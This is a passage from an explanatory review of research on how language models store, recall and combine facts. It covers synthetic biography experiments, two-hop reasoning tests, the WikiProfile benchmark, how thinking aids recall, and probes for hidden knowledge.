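Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to find where in the text each fact became available. They ran the model on a biography, stopped just before each of the six facts and tried to read all six from the hidden state. With one biography per person, the accuracy of the employer probe stayed at about 2% until the words directly before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birthday, university and subject works at Meta. A question that gives only the name supplies none of those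 cues. With five varied biographies per person, the probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, so the model had tied them to the name. These probes read only the last layer, so they show which words give access to a fact but not how deep in the network the model stores it.

One experiment counts against the strictest version of the data view, on which each fact needs its own practice. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left everyone else with one. Accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The varied biographies seem to have taught the model a way of storing facts that it then applied to everyone in texts of the same kind.

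Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining also worked. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, having trained on only one biography per person. Fine-tuning on the same questions after pretraining did not work, so success depends partly on when the model is trained on questions that use its facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for a model to learn a fact rather than just memorise a text.

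Training on varied biographies lets models answer ordinary questions about people, but it does not let them use the facts in every other way. In the companion study, also part of *Physics of Language Models*, models with near-perfect recall still scored about 0% when asked to identify a person from the facts, unless the pretraining text had placed some of those facts before the name. Some models could recite a full birth date but failed when asked for the year alone. In another test, the researchers gave each university subject a made-up "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. After training on comparisons among 50,000 people, the model was right 53.9% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. When it first wrote down both subjects, it was right 99.6% of the time.

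### Answers that only look like combined facts

Two-hop questions are harder to interpret, because a model may give the right answer without combining two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to combine her birth year, 1984, with the fact that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, and a model can link the two without knowing anything about the Olympics. It could also answer without using her name, by guessing a country that often hosts events.

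Yang and colleagues built a test that blocks both routes. They searched 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose first item and answer appeared together in any document. They also asked each model the question with the name taken out ("In the year the person was born…") and discarded any question it could still answer. They excluded replies in which the model wrote down the intermediate step. Their measure is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, counting only those where it knows both single facts.

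Without these precautions, scores on a similar set of questions were about three times as high. In an earlier benchmark, 85% of the questions had a first item and an answer that appeared together in a public training corpus. On the stricter test, GPT-4o, one of the two best of the 41 models, combined the facts 7.6% of the time without writing out its steps and 92.8% of the time when it could write them out.

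GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of the questions whose bridge entity was a country and 5.7% of those where it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions in the dataset, 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, so the low overall score mostly reflects the year questions, and the country score rests on few questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often joins facts about countries. That would fit the view that training data decide which facts can be used, but for most of these models nobody outside the developer can check the training text.

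OLMo, an open model, is an exception because its developers released all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues followed 110 questions for which OLMo knew both of the facts needed at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of these cases it had learned both facts first. The first item and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Models can therefore combine facts without having seen the first item and the answer together, although OLMo seldom did.

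Invented facts give researchers firmer control over what a model has seen, because no earlier text can contain them. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They tried to teach their models how two-hop questions work by including the questions and answers for 450 of these chains in the training data. The models still performed at chance on the other chains, but they succeeded when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

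### What a model must practise before it can combine facts

Two studies from 2026 controlled what the models saw in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended the synthetic biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. The people were split into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group. Everyone had five varied biographies, which stated only single facts. The pretraining text also included statements that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", but only for people in the first group.

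After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group, which had never appeared in a two-hop statement in any role. They kept the biographies the same and wrote the added text in nine forms. Some forms named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and others left the name out, and the forms included both English sentences and structured records. The table shows five of the nine for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights.

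| Text added for the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Single-fact accuracy, second group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences, friend named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences, friend not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Two-hop records, friend not named | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences and records, with and without the name | 76% | 82% | 1% |

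Accuracy on two-hop questions about the second group never rose above chance. In some conditions the model had also forgotten many of the single facts about these people, probably because the added text took up 70% of each training batch. But it answered none of the two-hop questions correctly even where it knew both facts, so forgetting does not explain the failure. The clearest evidence comes from a Llama-style version with records that left out the friend's name, which recalled 99% of the second group's single facts but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

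Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see combined facts in pretraining to combine facts without written steps. The successes in the first group are weaker evidence of combining facts than they appear, because the test questions were new to fine-tuning but not necessarily to pretraining. The model may already have read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. Such a sentence puts the first item next to the answer, which is the shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude. The model's other scores also suggest that it used this shortcut. In the best condition, it could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it answered 76% of the questions that depend on knowing who that is. It scored 1% on questions with three steps. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text creates links for particular people and doesn't teach a reusable way of combining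 facts.

The second group never appeared in two-hop text, so the study's results don't show which kind of missing exposure mattered. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that can separate the kinds. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the model trained on every fact individually. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions, which left out the reserved 5% of the facts and used each of the others as a second step about seven times on average. The test questions fall into four types, depending on which of their two facts the two-hop training had used.

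| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | about 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | over 80% | 97% |
| yes | no | near 0% | 97% |
| no | no | near 0% | 84% |

In the standard transformer, success depended on whether the model had practised using the second fact as a second step. The model had learned all the single facts, but it could not use a reserved one in that position. It failed even when only one fact in twenty was reserved, though it had then normally practised other second steps from the same bridge entity. It could use a reserved fact as the first step, but only after longer training.

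Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had already isolated the role of the second fact. They removed certain facts from the second position in the training questions but kept them everywhere else, including the first position. The model then failed whenever one of these facts was the second step, but did no worse on other questions. The more often a fact had been the second step in training, the sooner the model could use it in new questions. A model trained only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, also learned to answer new combinations, but more slowly.

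Ye and colleagues also give a reason for caution about reading hidden states. Early in training, they could decode the bridge entity from their model's hidden state about 92% of the time, even though the model could not yet answer any new two-hop questions. Later, the hidden states for the same entity, reached through different first facts, became more similar, and the model began to answer questions that combined facts in new ways as this happened. The two-hop training therefore seems to teach the model to represent an entity consistently, and to teach its upper layers to look up particular facts from that representation.

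This may explain why, in the study by Balesni and colleagues, a real fact from pretraining could serve as the second step but an invented one could not. If pretraining text refers to the programming language Python in many indirect ways and often goes on to mention its creator, the model was trained on that second step many times before it was trained on the invented person who liked Python. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

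### Whether data make architecture irrelevant

Karmim and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 and Llama-style models, and Allen-Zhu and Li found theirs in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs. This agreement shows that the result holds across closely related designs, which is not enough to conclude that architecture hardly matters and only the text counts. Karmim and colleagues changed components such as the small neural network in each layer, but information still passed through the stack of layers once.

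The looped transformer of Zhang and colleagues is a more informative comparison, because only the architecture changed and the training questions stayed the same. The looped model answered most questions with a reserved second fact. Training on a fact in combination is therefore necessary in a standard transformer but not in every architecture. The looped model still trained on hundreds of thousands of two-hop questions about other facts, but it needed fewer kinds of training examples because it could also use a fact learned for the first step in the second.

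Extra training can produce part of the same effect in a standard transformer. Zhang and colleagues took the hidden states for the reserved facts and trained only the upper layers to answer from them. Accuracy improved substantially on both failing types of question, although the training included no new two-hop examples. In another variant, they fed all the single facts directly into the upper four layers during training. The model then answered nearly every question in which only the second fact was reserved. But its accuracy was only about 4% when both facts were reserved, and it fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was. A second copy of the facts in the upper layers therefore does not fully replace a design that uses the same layers twice.

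The training objective, meaning what the model has to predict, also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning objective then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. However, seeing text in both directions is not enough by itself. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and it failed to retrieve most facts about their invented people even in the ordinary direction. It tended to predict a hidden word from its neighbours, such as a state from the city before it, so it did not link the place to the person. Diffusion models, which also don't follow a strict left-to-right order, provide a further test.

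The need for varied data suggests that data can compensate for what an architecture lacks. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four steps. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the steps. A carefully ordered curriculum reduced the amount of data needed but did not remove the problem. Text alone therefore cannot make up for too few layers. It is uncertain whether looping would reduce the data needed in a full-size language model, given how badly looped designs did when Zhang and Chen trained them to predict every token.

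## The view that models fail at recall and recover with thinking

The recall view concerns models that already exist, which a different architecture or richer training text cannot help. On this view, the strongest of these models have stored nearly all the facts in an encyclopedia, and most of their factual errors come from failing to retrieve what they have stored. If so, thinking can help even with questions that need no reasoning, much as someone trying to remember a name may find it by going over what else they know about the person.

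### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

The main evidence comes from WikiProfile, the benchmark behind the Oasis example. Calderon and colleagues built it from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to find questions with more than one right answer. The team discarded a fact if any of its questions failed the checks, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

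One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In two tasks, the model gets the article up to the point where Paterson's name appears. It continues the text in one and answers a question about the bassist in the other. Four more questions come without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

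Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. The grade of a question is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals, which are rare, do not count. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the article, always with thinking off. It knows a fact if it passes all four of the open questions without the article, and the researchers tested this with thinking off and on. The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

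| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

Suppose an article states the invented fact that Ilse Varn designed the clock tower at Dunmarrow, and a model gives the following numbers of correct answers out of eight.

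| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 7 | – |
| Answer a question after the article text | 6 | – |
| Who designed the tower? (close to the article) | 8 | 8 |
| Who designed the tower? (conversational) | 7 | 8 |
| What did Varn design? (close to the article) | 3 | 7 |
| What did Varn design? (conversational) | 5 | 6 |

The model encodes the fact, since it passes both tasks with the article. Without thinking, it fails one reversed question with a grade of 3/8, so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four questions and answers that reversed question correctly seven times out of eight, so the profile is recall with thinking. If only four of those eight answers had been correct, the grade would have been exactly 0.5 and the profile would have been recall failure.

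### Results for models from Google and OpenAI

The 13 models include models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. The table shows seven of the 13. Its last column is calculated from the others, which give shares of the whole benchmark.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
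| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts in the benchmark even though they encode them. Thinking reduces these failures to 11% and 12%. About an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining errors and about a quarter of GPT-5's involve facts that the model does not encode.

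Larger Gemma models directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode, rising from 6% to 47% with size, though their recall is still far from complete. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these models that a larger size mainly increases what a model stores and does not necessarily improve its recall. Failures of direct recall do rise with size, from 13% of the benchmark in the smallest model to 40% in the two largest. But a fact counts as a recall failure only if the model encodes it, and the largest Gemma encodes more than five times as many facts as the smallest.

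Facts from rarely visited pages are harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited, so the gap grew from 5 points to about 21. The gap was wider in recall than in encoding for all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models. Page visits only approximate how often a fact appears in the training data, which the researchers could not see.

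### Reversed facts that models recognise

The reversal curse was first found in models fine-tuned on invented facts, but it also appears in WikiProfile. The larger models fail only on the reversed questions for 40 to 50% of the facts they do not know. But the difficulty disappears in multiple choice, where nine of the models did better on reversed questions. The pattern remained when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

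Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models hold the link in both directions and fail only to recall it in one. Multiple choice can't establish that, because the options put the missing name in the prompt. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, a model can start from the option "Love and Money", recall its bassist, following the order in the article, and check that name against the question. This requires only a link from the band to the bassist. A model can also rule out options such as Friends Again, which the question mentions as the members' former band.

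Recognition still shows that the model has information it failed to use, and it gives the model a way to recover the answer. For example, the model can list several Scottish bands and check who played bass in each, which turns a reversed question into a series of direct ones. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. With thinking, its recall rose by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

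### Why thinking might help with a simple fact

Thinking is obviously useful when a question needs several steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why it also helps with one-step questions, such as naming a bassist. Thinking may make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It may let the model deduce the answer from other facts, for example by working out which Manchester clubs hosted new bands when Oasis formed. Or it may help the model find the stored fact.

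If thinking only made answers more varied, a model might go from no correct answers out of eight to two, but it would be unlikely to go from two to eight. The researchers therefore counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once and how many it answered correctly nearly every time. Thinking raised both counts in models trained to think, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so luck cannot be the main explanation. In three of the Gemma 3 models, which think only when prompted, thinking raised the chance of at least one correct answer but made the models less consistent. GPT-4.1, which also had no special training to think, improved slightly on both counts. The benefit may depend on training, although these models differ in many other ways.

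To separate deduction from recall, Calderon and colleagues looked at which facts thinking recovered. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of those they did not encode. The researchers regard recall as the simpler explanation, since single facts require no deduction. However, they acknowledge that a model that encodes a fact probably also encodes more of the related facts from which it could deduce the answer. The model may also be closer to the pass mark on encoded facts before it starts to think, so a small improvement from any source would be enough for more of them to pass.

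The 40 to 65% figure is also slightly too high as a measure of what thinking gains. It counts facts that a model knows only with thinking but does not subtract those it knows only without thinking. A fact near the pass mark can also pass on a second attempt by chance. The separate counts of correct answers with thinking on and off avoid these problems and still show a benefit.

### Turning thinking on and off in the same model

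Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking produces the benefit. They used three models that let the user turn thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching thinking on or off doesn't change the weights, so each model has the same stored facts in both conditions. They collected up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates.

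Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n collected answers are correct, the standard estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows whether a correct answer is within the model's reach at all.

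Thinking raised pass@k in all three models on both question sets. The gain was often larger at high k, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking gives models access to answers they would otherwise almost never produce. But models can also score better at high k by guessing. If a question asks for a year, a hundred varied guesses may well include the right one. The gains in pass@1 are better evidence of recall because pass@1 allows only one attempt.

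If thinking helped mainly by breaking a question into steps, complex questions should gain the most. In SimpleQA-Verified, they did not gain clearly more than simple ones. But about nine in ten questions in that benchmark need only one step, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

#### Meaningless text

A model might benefit from having more tokens to process, whatever they contain. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once consistently did worse than repeating it, so being in thinking mode does not by itself explain the gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler improved performance up to 2,048 tokens and reduced it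 beyond that.

Elsewhere in the study, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that filler alone can produce most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Filler did less well at high k, where it never matched ordinary thinking.

The filler result does not fit neatly with the idea that facts are stored in the wrong layers. On that view, writing out John Lennon's name helps because the name re-enters the model at the first layer. Filler can't carry a fact back this way, because the researchers fixed its text in advance. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no additional layers. Some failures of recall must therefore be fixable without sending a fact back to earlier layers as text.

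#### Related facts

A model's thinking usually contains facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking turned off. The list improved pass@k considerably more than filler of similar length. It helped even more when they put it in place of the model's thinking, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far fewer tokens.

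In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when given a list of the other facts, with the statement about the tenth king removed. When given filler instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, in which related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, as thinking of one word can bring a related word to mind.

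The experiment shows that the facts help, but not always by helping the model recall the answer. Someone given the first nine kings in order only needs to continue the list to name the tenth. The researchers removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so a list could still mention the right name in another context, and the model might then recognise the name instead of recalling it. *From Storage to Access* (2026) extends the idea by training one model to supply linking facts to a second model, whose weights stay fixed, for questions that need several steps. It also supplies some facts retrieved from outside the models, so it does not test recall alone.

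#### Invented facts

False facts in a model's thinking can also prime it to answer wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Difficult questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts with false facts against the accuracy of attempts with only true ones and fitted a line. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which points to a smaller effect than the overall figures suggest. The researchers didn't insert the false facts themselves, so a false fact could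 also be a sign that an attempt was already going wrong.

Keeping only attempts with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are simulated and depend on checking the facts by web search. A system that can search the web could often look up the answer directly.

#### Whether "off" means off

All these comparisons assume that a model does not reason when its thinking is off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer reduced this behaviour, but lowered accuracy on such questions by about 15 points on average across five models.

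If models reason in their visible answers with thinking turned off, comparing results with thinking on and off understates how much thinking adds. WikiProfile might also count some facts as encoded that a model had worked out. The effect on Calderon and colleagues' results is probably small, because they asked for short answers without explanation, and a question about a bassist gives a model less reasoning to write out than an algebra problem does. Checking the responses for reasoning would still be safer than assuming that turning thinking off prevents it.

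### The gap that the scoring rules create

WikiProfile asks a model to pass either of two tasks to encode a fact and all of four questions to know it. These rules produce a gap even when all six are equally difficult. Suppose a model passes each one independently with probability 0.8. Then

P(encodes) = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96

P(knows) = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The model would appear to encode 96% of the facts and know 41%, even though it does equally well with and without the article. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. This shrinks the artificial gap but does not remove it. Calderon and colleagues show that their main findings hold under other pass marks, including a requirement of more than 99% correct answers. Changing the pass mark does not address this problem, because a fact still counts as encoded if the model passes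 either of two questions, and as known only if it passes all of four.

The result for rare facts is especially open to doubt. Suppose the chance of passing a question is 0.93 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones, with or without the article. The encoding rates would be 99.5% and 94.7%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The rates for knowing would be 75% and 35%, a wider gap than the model showed. Rare facts are evidently harder, but the figures do not prove that the difficulty is in recalling them rather than storing them.

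The comparison of direct and reversed questions avoids the problem, because a model must pass two questions in each direction. The number of tests therefore can't explain GPT-5's lower recall on reversed questions. It also can't explain the multiple-choice results or the differences between thinking on and off, where the questions and the rules stay the same. Gekhman and colleagues do not use WikiProfile's rules, so the objection does not apply to their results.

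The strict definition of knowing also widens the gap for GPT-5, which fails to know 35% of the facts it encodes, but only 17% if it has to pass just the direct questions. Even the 17% rests on unequal tests, since knowing a fact requires passing both of two questions, while encoding it requires passing either of two tasks. A large part of the gap therefore depends on requiring a model to answer in both directions, which is a reasonable standard for robust knowledge but a demanding one for recall.

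*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of little-known facts for which sources document more than one answer, also distinguishes recalling any answer from recalling all of them. The three strongest models recalled no verified answer in only 2.19 to 2.65% of cases. Recalling every documented answer was much harder. Open models with fewer than ten billion weights did so in 5.48% of cases on average, and the best open model with over a trillion weights did so in 52.38%. Additional thinking helped some of the strongest models considerably, but in two examples it led a model to settle on one account and leave out the other.

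That study does not replace profiling newer models on the same facts. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary of their work covers the same 13 models, none newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the figures leave out GPT-6 Astra. A full profile of one frontier model costs about $500, so an update would not be expensive.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

Another kind of test, which doesn't use WikiProfile's definitions, also supports the recall view. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by giving them the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. If a model splits "Boardwalk" into "Board" and "walk", it receives "Board" and must produce the rest. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue for a one-token answer would be the whole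 answer.

On three sets of English questions, the single token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In 13 of the 16 models, including two with 70 and 72 billion weights, it corrected between 40 and 50%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the token corrected about the same proportion of their errors. A random first token made every model worse, so the benefit did not come from starting the model's answer alone.

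The cue gives away part of the answer, so a model that has never read about Oasis's first gig might still complete "Board" as "Boardwalk" because it is a common word. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct beginnings with more confidence, which suggests that they had some knowledge of the answer. The models could also use reasoning, without the cue, to correct most of the errors that the cue corrected.

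However, the models could rarely find the right beginning without help. When the researchers had them try different first characters, accuracy rose very little, because the models usually chose their own wrong start even when they could recognise a good one. Thinking helps more than repeated guessing, perhaps because it changes the context before the model commits to an answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning can improve recall without any thinking.

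### Facts that models may never have stored

Calderon and colleagues found almost no missing facts in the strongest models, but *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports very different results. The study tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion weights on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Each question came in Arabic and English, and each model answered it eight times. The study classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

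Between 67 and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown for each model. Models from different families tended to miss the same facts. The overlap between two models' sets of unknown facts (the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but the overlap between unknown facts exceeded chance for every pair of models. The study suggests that the models share gaps in their training data.

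These results may differ from WikiProfile's for several reasons. None of the five models is as strong as Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5. The facts also seem much harder. Gemma 3 12B knew 24% of the WikiProfile facts without thinking, although it had to pass four questions about each. The newer Gemma 4 12B knew only 10% of the Arabic facts when asked in English, with one question per fact but a higher pass mark. Automatic marking also rejected some correct answers, which accounts for some of the difference. Estimated marking errors ranged from about 5 to 13% in the four models checked, too few to explain most of the unknown facts.

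A more basic difference is that the Arabic study did not test encoding as WikiProfile does, by giving a model the article up to the missing name. Part of its evidence for missing knowledge is that, for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight responses contained the correct answer. But a model can also fail to produce a fact it has encoded. Gemma 2 never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although a probe ranked it first among the possible answers.

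The study also trained probes on three of the models to distinguish known facts from unknown ones before the model began to answer. Given one fact of each kind, the probes ranked the known one higher 89 to 95% of the time. Such a probe can detect that a model is about to fail, but the signal could be the same whether the fact is missing or the model cannot retrieve it, and the study allows for both possibilities.

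The small effect of thinking is better evidence that most of these facts are missing. In Gemma 4 12B, thinking raised the share of known facts from 6.5 to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7% in English. When the researchers increased the average length of thinking in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 73 to 1,420 tokens on a sample of the facts, the share of known facts in Arabic rose only from 11.5 to 16.1%. If the models encoded most of the unknown facts, and thinking recovered them as often as it did in WikiProfile, the gains would have been many times larger.

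These models may be worse at using thinking than the ones Calderon and colleagues tested, so an unknown number of the Arabic facts could still be in their weights. Giving the five models the text of each article up to the answer, as WikiProfile does, would show how many of the facts they can reproduce. So far, near-complete encoding has been shown only for the strongest models of 2025 and for facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

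## The view that much of the gap comes from how it is measured

Asking why a model fails to use a fact assumes that the model holds the fact. WikiProfile's scoring rules show how a behavioural test can create part of a gap. Evidence from hidden states is also hard to interpret, because a probe's correct verdict may come from the model's knowledge, from the labelled examples that trained the probe, or from clues in the wording of the question. On the measurement view, many probe studies do not separate these sources, and much of the gap disappears when a study does.

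### Early claims about hidden states

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, described a way to answer yes–no questions from hidden states without any labelled examples. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat human errors, so its answers may be less accurate than the information inside it. The method turns each question into a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that a probe assigns to the two, training reduces

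(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the formula is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and the second part is small when one of them is close to zero. The resulting answers were slightly more reliable than the ones the models gave when asked. But any feature that consistently differs between a statement and its negation can make both parts small, so the method may find the most prominent such feature in the data, which need not be truth.

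Most later studies train their probes on labelled examples. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is correct, but that a probe trained for one skill does not work for others. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted a linear formula to hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples, and the formula often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did. Labels can teach such a formula the typical size of a statistic, which the model may not have been able to tell from the question. However, the formula's estimates were also better than the written answers when it had no labels for the statistic in question and relied on transferring what it had learned from other data.

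### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues gave the claim a precise form. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. A scoring method assigns every answer a number. The model's knowledge according to that method is

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

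The question about the Volvo B58 has two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The scores for Gemma 2 9B give these results:

| Scoring method | Pairs won by "Volvo" | Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Model judges the answer | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.625 |
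| Probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as a win.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities in the model's output, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain. One internal method, such as a probe, is therefore enough to show hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every possible external method. The study tested the three external methods in the table.

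Gekhman and colleagues chose questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author because these are hard to guess and have a single answer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the answer listed in Wikidata if the model had not produced it. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked the answers.

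The probe gave the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method. This is a relative gap, such as 0.70 against 0.50. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama, but these figures depend heavily on one external method, which asks the model to judge an answer. That method beat the other two everywhere and came fairly close to the probe in Llama, whose gap would have been considerably larger without it. The difference between the model families may therefore mostly reflect how well the models can judge an answer they are shown, and a better prompt could shrink the gap further.

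### Correct answers that never appear

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe ranked the correct answer, which Gekhman and colleagues had added, above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

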